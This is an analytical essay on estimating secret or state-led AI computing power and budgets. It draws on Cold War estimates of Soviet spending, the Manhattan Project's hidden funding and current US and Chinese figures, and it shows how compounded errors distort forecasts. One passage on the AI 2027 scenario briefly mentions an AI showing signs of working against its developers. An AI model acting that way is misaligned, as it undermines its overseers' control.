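National totals are too imprecise to reveal a secret project. A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about 5 percent of the chips in China, but the high and low estimates of China's total differ by 1.9 million. Ownership records help somewhat. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. They expect that much of the remainder could also be traced, which would leave about a million with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster in the world. But the limit does not cover chips that known companies own, because ownership records do not show what those chips are used for or on whose behalf.

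Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The threshold comes from a single study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and failed to identify four smaller ones. It assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, they think a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

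An image can show that a building is probably a data centre, but an analyst needs other evidence, such as company records or a whistleblower's account, to learn what it is for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and most of them have nothing to do with secret AI work.

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a load of 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, would be hard to pick out among millions of mid-size business customers. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that a group of about 2,000 chips would draw 3.3 megawatts, a third of the satellite threshold. For secret networks of groups this size or smaller, it calculates how many random physical inspections would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one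 group. Outsiders would need electricity companies to share their records or site owners to allow inspections, and they are unlikely to get either when the suspected project belongs to the government.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing power China could hide under a future agreement with the US to monitor AI chips. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent effort that began a year before the agreement could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent range) without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the US enforces the agreement well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the same work as showing that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the top of the group's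 range, so it is a pessimistic estimate rather than a central one.

The group's median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the US discovers the project. That would be 7 percent of all the chips sold by the end of 2025, but the scenario is set in the late 2020s, when the world has many more chips. Applying the scenario's percentages to the 2025 total gives 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. The upper figure is more than Colossus had in March 2025. Members of the group had different intuitions about these numbers and still consider them very uncertain. No agreement of this kind is in force, and no one has publicly tested the estimates against a real hidden AI data centre.

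## Past estimates of secret budgets that could later be checked

Analysts can rarely check an estimate of government AI spending against the true figure. They can check estimates of some older secret budgets, at least roughly, because archives, leaks and disclosure laws later revealed more about those budgets. The most thoroughly debated case is Soviet defence spending, which the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated throughout the Cold War.

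### How the CIA priced the Soviet armed forces

The Soviet government published a defence budget every year, but by the 1970s it was plainly false. It stayed between 17 billion and 18 billion rubles a year while the economy kept growing. The CIA ignored it and used a "building block" method, which Harrison (2003) describes in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*:

1. Estimate from intelligence how much of each item, such as a type of tank, the Soviet forces bought or used in a year.
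2. Multiply each quantity by a dollar price from a fixed year, and add up the results.
3. Convert the total to rubles, with real Soviet prices where analysts knew them and estimated exchange ratios where they did not.

The dollar total showed roughly what it would cost the US to field the same forces. The ruble total showed how much of a burden those forces were on the Soviet economy, and it depended much more on the third step. Suppose the CIA counted 1,000 tanks and priced them at $500,000 each, for a total of $500 million. Changing the conversion rate from 0.4 to 0.8 rubles to the dollar would raise their cost from 200 million to 400 million rubles, doubling their estimated burden without changing the number of tanks.

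Something similar happened in May 1976, when the CIA published new ruble estimates. CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a later history of the agency's work, gives the old and new figures in constant 1970 prices:

| | Estimate in 1975 | Estimate in May 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet defence spending in 1970 | 29bn rubles | 40bn–50bn rubles |
| Soviet defence spending in 1975 | 34bn rubles | 55bn–60bn rubles |
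| Yearly growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of national output | Under 8% | 11–13% |

The estimate for 1975 rose by 62 to 76 percent, though people often call this a doubling. The CIA attributed about 90 percent of the increase to a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs. The other 10 percent was 2.1 to 2.6 billion rubles, or 6 to 8 percent of the old total, so its count of Soviet forces and programmes had barely changed. The CIA kept its view of what those forces could do, but now thought Soviet industry needed far more resources to equip them.

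Critics doubted that prices explained so much. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, an article from the time, pointed out that the CIA had doubled its estimates of both total defense spending and the share that went on weapons, which rose to 40 percent. Together, these changes quadrupled estimated spending on weapons, which suggested to the writer that the CIA had underestimated their number or quality too. What had prompted the revision was also disputed. A secret Soviet figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970 had reached the West, but the CIA insisted it would have raised its estimate anyway.

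The CIA's next big mistake was overestimating the quantity of weapons the Soviet Union was buying. Until 1982, it reported that Soviet defence spending was still growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. Its analysts then rechecked their physical estimates and found that weapons purchases had been flat since about 1976. Assuming 4.5 percent annual growth for seven years would have overstated those purchases by 36 percent. According to the CIA history, senior CIA officials and the Pentagon strongly resisted the correction when it came out in 1983, during President Reagan's military build-up.

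### What the post-Soviet evidence added

In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that its defence spending was much higher than it had reported, and two former officials later published figures for earlier years on the same basis. Harrison compares their figure for 1980 with earlier estimates, including those of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which was independent and relied on published Soviet data.

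| Source | Spending in 1980 | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, high estimate | 107bn rubles | 17.3% |
| CIA | 94bn rubles | 15.2% |
| Official figure, 1989 basis | 48.9bn rubles | 7.9% |
| SIPRI | 48.7bn rubles | 7.9% |
| Budget published at the time | 17.1bn rubles | 2.8% |

The published budget left out 65 percent of the spending that officials later admitted. They had moved weapons purchases and military research into the budget for the national economy.

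Compared with the later official figure, SIPRI's estimate appears right and the CIA's almost 100 percent too high. The CIA's old estimate would have been closer, reaching about 39 billion rubles by 1980 at 3 percent growth (though in 1970 prices). But the official figure also reflects artificially low prices, because the Soviet state subsidised its arms industry. By one account, a ruble spent by the defence ministry bought three to four times as much machinery as a civilian ruble.

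The economist Dmitri Steinberg asked Soviet statisticians and former defence managers about these hidden costs. The highest total he could support for 1989 was 133 billion rubles, 1.7 times the official 77.3 billion. The same ratio would raise the 1980 figure to about 84 billion, much closer to the CIA's estimate than to SIPRI's. SIPRI's estimate seems to have been about right for the defence ministry's own spending, while the CIA's may have been close to what the weapons cost the country.

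A much higher figure for Soviet defence spending, 165.6 billion rubles in 1980, comes from a photocopy of what appeared to be a secret Soviet report. The economist Peter Wiles received it unsolicited in 1991 or 1992. Harrison noticed that the report's four largest spending categories were exactly 40, 25, 10 and 10 percent of the total, which is too neat for a record of real spending. He found almost nothing to corroborate the report and could not establish whether it was genuine. The dispute over Soviet defence spending therefore narrowed after the Soviet Union collapsed, but it was not settled.

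Agreement between rival estimates was also weak evidence. Steven Rosefielde, one of the CIA's harshest critics, reached similar ruble totals, but he started from the CIA's own weapon counts.

### How the Manhattan Project got its money

The US hid spending in ordinary accounts too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion by the end of the Second World War. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime science and had access to all the project's secrets, told President Roosevelt that it would cost $400 million, a fifth of the eventual cost. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes Bush's warning that defending the request before an appropriations committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush advised Roosevelt to ask Congress for money that the president could spend at his discretion.

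In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Robert Patterson, the War Department's second-ranking official, wrote that the money for the atomic bomb had come from the army's Corps of Engineers and from an account he supervised called "Expediting Production". When that account ran short in February 1945, he asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into it. An outsider could have read every line of the appropriations without finding any mention of a bomb.

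Several groups in Congress knew of the Manhattan Project, but few members knew much about it. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had discussed it with the Speaker and other House leaders. Members of two House subcommittees learned in closed sessions that a very secret project needed a lot of money, and one of the subcommittees heard that it had already spent $1.2 billion. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, eight legislators knew the real purpose of $800 million authorised in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, was not officially informed, and Stimson persuaded him to drop his questions, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. When Congressman Engel threatened to demand an investigation, Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of the costs of land, housing and roads,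 which would have been accurate but revealed almost nothing about the project's purpose.

The work itself was much harder to hide. The project employed 120,000 people, struggled to recruit more, and set off rumours that constituents passed on to Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. If we assume, for illustration, that each worker cost $3,000 a year, wages alone came to $360 million a year. An outsider who knew only the size of the workforce could have estimated the yearly cost to within a factor of two or three.

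### What outsiders knew about US intelligence spending

The US kept its total intelligence budget secret for decades, but official slips revealed some of the figures. In 1994, a few months after Congress had voted to keep the budget classified, a House subcommittee accidentally published part of it. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Congress Mistakenly Publishes Intelligence Budget* (1994) lists the requests for the CIA, for the Pentagon's share of the national programme and for tactical intelligence. Newspapers in those years commonly put the total at about $28 billion, which was only about 5 percent above the first official figure, $26.6 billion for 1997. That estimate was more accurate than the CIA's estimates for the Soviet Union, but the official slips had helped a lot.

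The government released one more total, $26.7 billion for 1998, and then stopped. Officials swore in court that further releases would damage national security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Discloses National Intelligence Program Budget*. A 2007 law forced them to publish the amount appropriated each year for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA and other national agencies, starting with $43.5 billion for FY2007. Federation of American Scientists records show that the total for the Pentagon's separate Military Intelligence Program first appeared alongside it for FY2010, at $27 billion, when the national program received $53.1 billion. Comparing the FY2007 figure with the combined FY2010 total of $80.1 billion would show growth of 84 percent in three years, although the national program grew by only 22 percent.

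In August 2013 The Washington Post published parts of the FY2013 budget request for the national programme, which the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The request came to $52.6 billion, the same total that officials had already disclosed. Outside experts had known that total but misjudged how the agencies divided it. The CIA had requested $14.7 billion, far more than they had thought.

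Estimates of secret AI spending face the same difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* puts the two programmes at $106.3 billion for FY2024. AI spending would be $1.1 billion if its share were 1 percent and $10.6 billion if it were 10 percent. The official total is exact but does not narrow this range. The newest release from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, is *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), which gives a request of $81.9 billion and no breakdown.

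### The dispute over China's defence budget

Estimates of Chinese defence spending differ threefold, and nobody can yet check them in this way. In *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024), Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham agree that China spends more than its official budget but reject the highest estimates. The table compares their figure with those of SIPRI and the Pentagon. The estimates do not all treat prices the same way.

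| Estimate for 2024 | Amount | Multiple of the official budget |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget (1.67tn yuan) | $232bn | 1.0 |
| SIPRI | $314bn | 1.4 |
| Pentagon | $330bn–450bn | 1.4–1.9 |
| Fravel and colleagues | $471bn | 2.0 |
| Highest claims | $700bn | 3.0 |

Part of the dispute is about omitted items. In a shorter article, *China's Defense Spending* (2024), the same three researchers object that the high estimates add categories to China's total without adding similar ones to the American total. An analyst who adds China's coast guard, for example, should also add the US Coast Guard, which is outside the Pentagon's budget. Such choices greatly affect comparisons. A Chinese total of $700 billion is about 80 percent of the Pentagon's budget that year, while Fravel and colleagues put China at 36 percent of comparable US spending, which implies an American total of about $1.3 trillion.

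The other part is about purchasing power. Money buys roughly 1.7 times as much in China as the exchange rate suggests, and multiplying the Pentagon's range by 1.7 gives $560 billion to $765 billion. An analyst can reach $700 billion by applying this general price ratio to all of the spending. The ratio may be reasonable for soldiers' food and housing, but Fravel and colleagues point out that some technologies cost China more than they cost the US, for instance because of trade barriers.

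Suppose export controls force a Chinese buyer to pay 1.5 times the American price for advanced AI chips. A budget of $1 billion then buys chips that would cost $667 million in the US. Multiplying the budget by 1.7 to adjust for purchasing power would value those chips at $1.7 billion, more than two and a half times their American price. An analyst estimating PLA spending on AI equipment should therefore not raise the part spent on foreign chips in this way.

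### Which of these errors apply to AI

Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, argues that the debate over China's budget closely resembles the one over the Soviet Union's, and that the US should again train economists to estimate such budgets. The parallel applies only partly to AI, because prices are easier to estimate. The CIA had to guess what a Soviet missile cost because the Soviet Union had no market prices. Nvidia sells the same chips to thousands of customers, and an analyst can check an assumed price against its accounts. Chinese-made chips are harder to price, since state subsidies may hold down their prices much as they held down the price of Soviet weapons.

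Omitted categories are at least as serious a problem for estimates of AI spending, and secrecy is only one cause. Wellerstein describes two estimates of US nuclear weapons spending over ten years, one of $200 billion and one of $700 billion, even though most of the spending was public. The estimates differed mainly because of disagreement about which costs to count and how far projects would overrun. For AI, it is similarly unclear how to count cloud contracts, electricity and staff.

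Shared data centres add a difficulty that Cold War estimators mostly did not have. Only the Soviet armed forces used a Soviet missile, but an intelligence agency and a bank can use the same chip in a commercial data centre on the same day. Suppose an analyst estimates that a data centre's equipment cost about $3 billion, accurate to within 20 percent. The true cost is then between $2.4 billion and $3.6 billion. If the government's share of the use could be anything from 5 to 50 percent, its part of the $3 billion estimate is between $150 million and $1.5 billion.

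Sharing also removes some of the clues that revealed the Manhattan Project, whose managers had to build factories that no one else needed and find workers for them. A secret AI project could rent existing machines, although a very large new site would still be hard to hide from satellites.

Estimators' incentives are harder to correct for because they do not always bias estimates in the same direction. Critics accused the CIA of making the Soviet Union look weaker than it was, yet by the early 1980s the agency was overstating the growth of Soviet weapons purchases. Incentives seem to explain why errors persisted better than how they began. The CIA had reasons to assume steady growth in 1977, but by 1983 senior officials were resisting evidence against it. Someone who wants a larger American AI budget has a similar reason not to check a high estimate of Chinese AI spending.

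Governments also have incentives to misreport, but these differ between the Soviet case and AI. Soviet leaders understated military spending to influence arms control talks. Chinese officials have to meet a published target for national computing power, which gives them a reason to count generously, though they may still want to hide the military's share. An analyst who assumes that all official Chinese figures are too low, as the Soviet ones were, could correct the computing total in the wrong direction.

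## What the uncertainty means for forecasts of state-led AI

Forecasts of state-led AI estimate how capable a government's systems could become, which depends on more than the budget. The state also has to spend part of the money on computing, obtain chips, gather enough of them in one project and keep them running, and its developers have to use them well. Each of these steps has to be estimated, and the errors in the estimates multiply.

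### From a budget to a capable system

This table applies the chain to a hypothetical Chinese state project in 2026 that has one year of state money to build with. Each range is a rough judgement, meant to leave a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the low and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high.

| Link | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| State money for AI in a year | $15bn | $60bn | 4 |
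| Share spent on AI computing | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| H100-equivalents obtained per $1bn | 12,500 | 50,000 | 4 |
| Share of those chips gathered in one project | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Use rate (useful work as a share of rated speed) | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Developers' skill, compared with the best | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |

The $15 billion is close to the low estimate for China's state-backed funds and state telecom operators together. The $60 billion is what China would spend each year if the state paid for the whole draft 2 trillion yuan data centre plan. The nearest evidence for the share spent on computing comes from four big American technology companies, which put 33 to 55 percent of their 2024 capital spending into AI servers, according to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). A state budget's share could easily fall outside that range, because the budget also pays for research and networks.

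The chip figures correspond to $80,000 and $20,000 per H100-equivalent. IDC and Inspur's forecast for the Chinese market works out at about $82,000, and the largest alleged smuggling case at about $18,000. A state that doubled its budget might get much less than twice the computing power, though. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that US controls on chipmaking equipment make it costlier for China to produce chips at scale.

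The least certain part of the estimate is the share of computing power gathered in one project. At the end of 2025, China's monitoring platform could assign work to 11 percent of the computing power it monitored. The 80 percent figure comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which China sends most of its new chips to a single site. The use rates, 40 percent for training models and 10 percent for running them for users, are Dean's assumptions. Nobody seems to have measured the skill of state developers separately, so the table is based on the assumption that a weak team needs three times as much computing power as the best team to get the same result.

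### How the errors multiply

Multiplying all the low values gives a project equivalent to 125 H100s running at full speed and used by the best developers. Multiplying all the high values gives 576,000, or 4,600 times as many. Either result would require six separate errors in the same direction.

*Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations* has a better rule for combining such ranges. It assumes that the errors are independent and lognormal, which means that the true value is as likely to be more than twice the central estimate as less than half of it. The calculation has three steps:

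1. Take the natural logarithm of each ratio in the last column, which gives 1.39, 1.10, 1.39, 2.08, 1.39 and 1.10.
2. Square these numbers and add them up, which gives 12.5.
3. Take the square root, 3.54, and convert it back from a logarithm: e to the power of 3.54 is about 34.

The combined range is therefore 34-fold. It runs from about 1,450 to 50,000 full-speed H100s, with a central estimate of 8,500.

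The choice of method changes the conclusion. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the 30 percent use rate that Dean assumes for a whole company, that is about 510,000 full-speed H100s. Multiplying the highs would make the Chinese state project bigger than OpenAI, while the logarithmic method puts even the top of its range at a tenth of OpenAI's size. (The comparison is a little unfair to the state project, which has only one year's purchases.)

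Risk analysts call the first mistake compounded conservatism. Multiplying several cautious, upper-end values gives a result far more extreme than any one of them, as *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* explains. Here each high has a 1 in 20 chance of being too low, but the true result has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of exceeding the product of all six. A planner who multiplies the highs may mistake a nearly impossible result for a reasonable worst case.

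The 34-fold range is too narrow if the errors are related, and some of them probably are. A government that decided on a crash programme would raise the budget, spend more of it on computing and put more of the chips in one place. If those three factors always moved together, the range would widen to about 160-fold. Forecasters would do better to make two forecasts, one with a crash programme and one without, and estimate how likely each scenario is.

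By the same arithmetic, it would be more useful to know the share of chips gathered in one project than the state's exact AI budget. Knowing the share would narrow the range from 34-fold to 17-fold, while knowing the budget would narrow it only to 26-fold. Most of the effort in this field goes into the budget, partly because governments publish documents about it.

### Turning an error into years

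The computing power of leading AI projects grows so quickly that even a large error in estimating it may shift a forecast by only a year or two. If it grows by a factor of g each year, an error of a factor of k corresponds to ln k ÷ ln g years of growth. With a tenfold error and fourfold annual growth, that is 2.30 ÷ 1.39, or about 1.7 years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six. At the central rate, a tenfold error in estimated computing power equals 1.4 years of growth. Across the range, it equals 1.3 to 1.7 years.

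| What is growing | Growth per year | Threefold error | Tenfold error | 34-fold range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chip capacity sold worldwide | 2.5× | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |
| Leading company in Dean's forecast | 3.4× | 0.9 years | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | 4× | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| Computing used to train leading models | 5× | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |

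At the newest growth rate for training compute, the whole 34-fold range equals 2.2 years of growth, or about 1.1 years either side of the central estimate. More recent spending data are consistent with that rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Chip performance per dollar also improves by 49 percent a year, so computing power would grow roughly 4.5-fold to sixfold a year.

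If the leading companies' computing power grew more slowly, the same error in an estimate would correspond to a longer lag. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), these companies have been taking a rising share of the world's chips, which they cannot do forever. If their growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, the rate for new chip capacity, a tenfold error would correspond to 2.5 years. The formula also measures only the current lag, meaning how long ago the leader had the same computing power. That lag will increase each year if a state project grows more slowly than the leader.

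A lag in computing power also doesn't translate directly into a lag in capability. Tao cites estimates that the US has five to ten times as much AI computing power as China, which would put China 1.0 to 1.4 years behind at the newest growth rate. Yet *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, cites a gap of about four months between the best Chinese and American models on a combined benchmark score. The group suspects that the benchmark understates the gap, because a four-month lag would imply that China had an equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, and the group saw no sign of one. Chinese developers may also have got more out of each chip or learned from American models. Either way, a forecast based on computing power alone would have overestimated China's lag by several months.

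### A centralised Chinese project

In *AI 2027*, China begins to nationalise its AI research in 2026. Almost half of the country's AI computing power goes to a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional company, and a new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant receives over 80 percent of new chips. In the scenario, China has 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, or 3 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Half of these are new that year: 800,000 from Huawei chips, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from legal imports.

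The scenario's forecast of 3 million was good. China's official total for June 2026 converts to 2.2 million, or 2.4 million by the state data institute's count, so the scenario was 23 to 36 percent too high. At the growth rate in Dean's forecast, that error equals two or three months of growth.

The forecast of a single national project has done much worse. The group wrote in its 2026 update that it "probably would have heard by now" if China had consolidated its AI projects. Suppose a forecaster had given consolidation a 30 percent chance and thought that, if it had happened, there was an 80 percent chance the news would be out by now. Hearing nothing should lower the forecaster's estimate to about 8 percent. The group still thought 12 percent was a reasonable figure for China's share, but had too little data to check its forecast for the largest Chinese company.

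Dean's explanation of the numbers shows that there was little evidence for the share of computing power gathered in one project. The estimate of China's total counts everything that four big Chinese companies own, plus half of the computing power in a "rest of the world" category, because much of that category is in Malaysia and Singapore. Dean assumes that the part used to develop advanced general-purpose AI will rise to 90 percent by the end of 2027, from a starting figure given as 20 percent in one passage and 40 percent in another. The summary on the AI 2027 website also puts the Chinese site at 10 percent of world computing power, but the full scenario's figures for early 2027 imply about 5 percent.

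Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 a Chinese national effort will have about 12 million H100-equivalents and a leading American company will have up to 20 million, which would put China five months behind in computing power. The lag would be 16 months if the Chinese figure were three times too high, and China would be six months ahead if it were three times too low. An underestimate that large is much less likely than an overestimate, because Dean already assumes that China puts 90 percent of its chips into the project. The project could be three times larger only if China had well over a third of the world's computing power.

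A change of this size would alter the plot as well as the dates. DeepCent is two months behind when the American company's leaders consider pausing to investigate signs that their AI is working against them, and the narrow lead is the main argument against a pause. That argument would be far weaker if the lead were more than a year. DeepCent's position depends on stolen American software as well as computing power.

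Uncertainty about Chinese resources has affected the scenario's dates less than other modelling choices have. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the expected date for full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before then. By the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the group's forecasts had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A threefold error in estimated computing power would shift the dates by less than either revision did.

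Some later forecasts reuse the group's assumptions. A separate *Compute Forecast*, for a scenario about Europe in 2031, uses the group's figure of 11 percent for China in 2026 and supports it with an Epoch AI estimate of 11.5 percent. But that estimate measures electrical capacity, and Epoch AI's figure for the same kinds of chips in H100-equivalents is about half as large, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The 11 percent may still be about right, since Epoch AI's count leaves out smuggled chips, but the 11.5 percent estimate does not confirm it.

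Conclusions about which country is ahead can hold even if an estimate is off by a factor of three. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), which considers government funding and computing power among other factors, judged China unlikely to overtake the US for long by its 2030 target date. If the US has five to ten times as much computing power as China, tripling the Chinese figure still leaves the US ahead by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3.

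### A US government project

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human-level abilities. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated what such a project might achieve with ample money and political support. They did not predict that it would happen.

Berg and Ho based their budget on two past US projects rather than on any government plan. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US national output at its peak and the Apollo programme 0.8 percent, equivalent to $122 billion and $244 billion a year in 2025. They estimated that three years of spending at the higher rate would pay for a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. When they instead projected Nvidia's sales to American customers, they got 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ operations.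 They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

They also found that the government could gain about a year without extra spending by pooling the country's computing power, which would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had. This table shows how both results change if the estimate of computing power is wrong by a factor of three, assuming fourfold yearly growth.

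| Forecast | As published | Three times too high | Three times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-scale spending and pooling | 2 years ahead | 1.2 years ahead | 2.8 years ahead |
| Pooling alone | About 1 year ahead | 0.3 years ahead | 1.9 years ahead |

Electricity could be a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho suggest. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. That is 0.27 kilowatts each, half of what Dean projects for 2027. They seem to have assumed that chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed draw 40 percent of their full power, but chips usually draw much more than that during training. At Dean's figure for power per chip, the project would need about 15 gigawatts, while the new gas-fired plants that Berg and Ho expected in 2027 would supply only 8.8 gigawatts.

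A project that starts from nothing now also could not meet the end-2027 date, since Epoch AI finds that the largest data centres take about two years to build. The closest item in an actual US budget is the Pentagon's request for $46.0 billion of AI infrastructure, which is less than a fifth of one year of Apollo-scale spending.

Other forecasts of a US project depend on politics rather than on a budget. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the US government to start asking whether it needed an AI Manhattan Project "somewhere around 26/27". *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes this forecast, and one reply to it calls the involvement of military and intelligence agencies inevitable. But agencies can be involved through contracts and security rules without gathering any chips, so their involvement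 alone is weak evidence for a state project.

### Whether state budgets matter

One side of the main disagreement holds that state budgets hardly matter because companies own most of the computing power. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put this year's spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, 2.7 times Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale budget. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend as much as the Pentagon's $46.0 billion in little more than a year. On this view, forecasters should follow company accounts and give government budgets little weight.

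The other side replies that a state does not need to own chips to use them. It can direct companies, rent from them or requisition what they have, so its current spending understates the computing power it could use. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. At that price, $46.0 billion would rent similar capacity for three years. The Pentagon already buys a lot from large technology firms. Chatham House cites contracts worth an estimated $53 billion between 2018 and 2022, though a contract's value is often a maximum.

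Directing companies is most plausible in China, where the state controls the telecom operators. The state can also control a model without gathering any chips. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what Beijing might do when a Chinese company builds a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. Officials might let the company release it, give ministries and trusted companies access first, or keep it inside laboratories and ministries. The last option would give the state far more control over the model than the first, even though the state would own no more computing power.

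Requisitioning chips would add the most computing power. The US government's three largest working supercomputers equal at most about 113,000 H100s, while a tenth of the AI chips operating in the US at the end of 2025 would have equaled about 1.2 million. That tenfold difference equals 1.4 years of growth at the newest rate. Berg and Ho suggest that the government could use the Defense Production Act to get its orders for power equipment filled first. They note that officials invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic.

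A dispute in February 2026 showed the power and limits of the Defense Production Act. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the company had until that Friday to comply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the legal answer depended on what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by that Friday and chosen instead to label the company a supply-chain risk and ban it from government work.

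The dispute shows that officials will consider compulsion in peacetime, and that they may prefer another tool when the law is unclear. It was about terms of use, so it did not test whether the government could seize chips. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* relays reports that senior officials have since discussed a different kind of control, in which the government would acquire stakes in major AI companies.

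Requisitioned chips would also be less useful than one would expect from their number. They would be spread over many sites, their existing users would lose service, and the engineers who know how to run them could resign. In *AI 2027* the US president decides against nationalising the leading company for a similar reason, after advisers warn that doing so would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs".

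The argument that budgets matter little is stronger for the next year or so, because a state that has not begun to gather chips will mostly have what it has bought or rented. Over three to five years, the argument that a state could requisition computing becomes stronger, especially in a war. A forecaster can treat state-owned and rented computing as the minimum and the national total as the maximum, then estimate how likely the government is to move from the minimum towards the maximum. Better budget data will improve the estimate of the minimum but reveal little about that likelihood.

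### The costs of being wrong

Overestimating a rival's AI spending can help to start a spending race. Suppose two governments each spend $10 billion a year on AI and want only to match each other, but each always estimates the other's spending at twice the true figure. Both will raise spending to $20 billion, then to $40 billion and $80 billion. Each increase will also seem to confirm the other side's estimate.

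People already use fear of a rival to justify state projects. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for deeper government involvement partly by claiming that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Better security would be a sensible response to that risk whatever China spends. But skipping safety tests makes sense only if the rival is close behind, and a figure like the $70 billion claim could make a distant rival look close.

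Underestimating a rival is also risky. A government that believes it has a large lead may neglect security, fail to enforce export controls or sign an agreement it cannot verify. Anthropic argues that democracies lead in computing power partly because of those controls, and that their main task is to avoid squandering this lead. The company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from such controls, but the risk it describes is real. Zakaria concludes more modestly from the wide range of estimates for China that the US should require cloud companies to know who their customers are. That would improve the estimate, and it is useful whether the present figure is too high or too low.

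Analysts should give a central figure and a range, and leave the decision-maker to add a safety margin once, because the harm from a wrong estimate depends on the decision. If analysts of budgets, chips and use rates each add their own margin, the margins compound, as they did in the 1 in 20,000 case. The CIA kept reporting steady growth in Soviet weapons purchases for years after the growth had stopped, and a margin hidden inside an estimate makes that kind of error harder to find.

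### Evidence that should change a forecast

The most useful observations concern the share of chips gathered in one project. In China, these would make a large state project more likely:

- The state platform becomes able to assign work to much more of the country's computing power. A rise from 6 percent to 30 percent would be worth a year at the newest growth rate.
- A single site approaches 1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 105,000, by Epoch AI's estimate of its size relative to Colossus 2.
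- The government issues bonds for the 2 trillion yuan plan and puts one operator in charge of most of the new chips.
- Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek stop releasing competing models and begin to share chips or staff.

In the US, the equivalent signs would be money from Congress for the Pentagon's AI infrastructure, a government lease of an entire large data centre, or a Defense Production Act order for AI chips. Another Pentagon contract with a $200 million ceiling should change forecasts very little.

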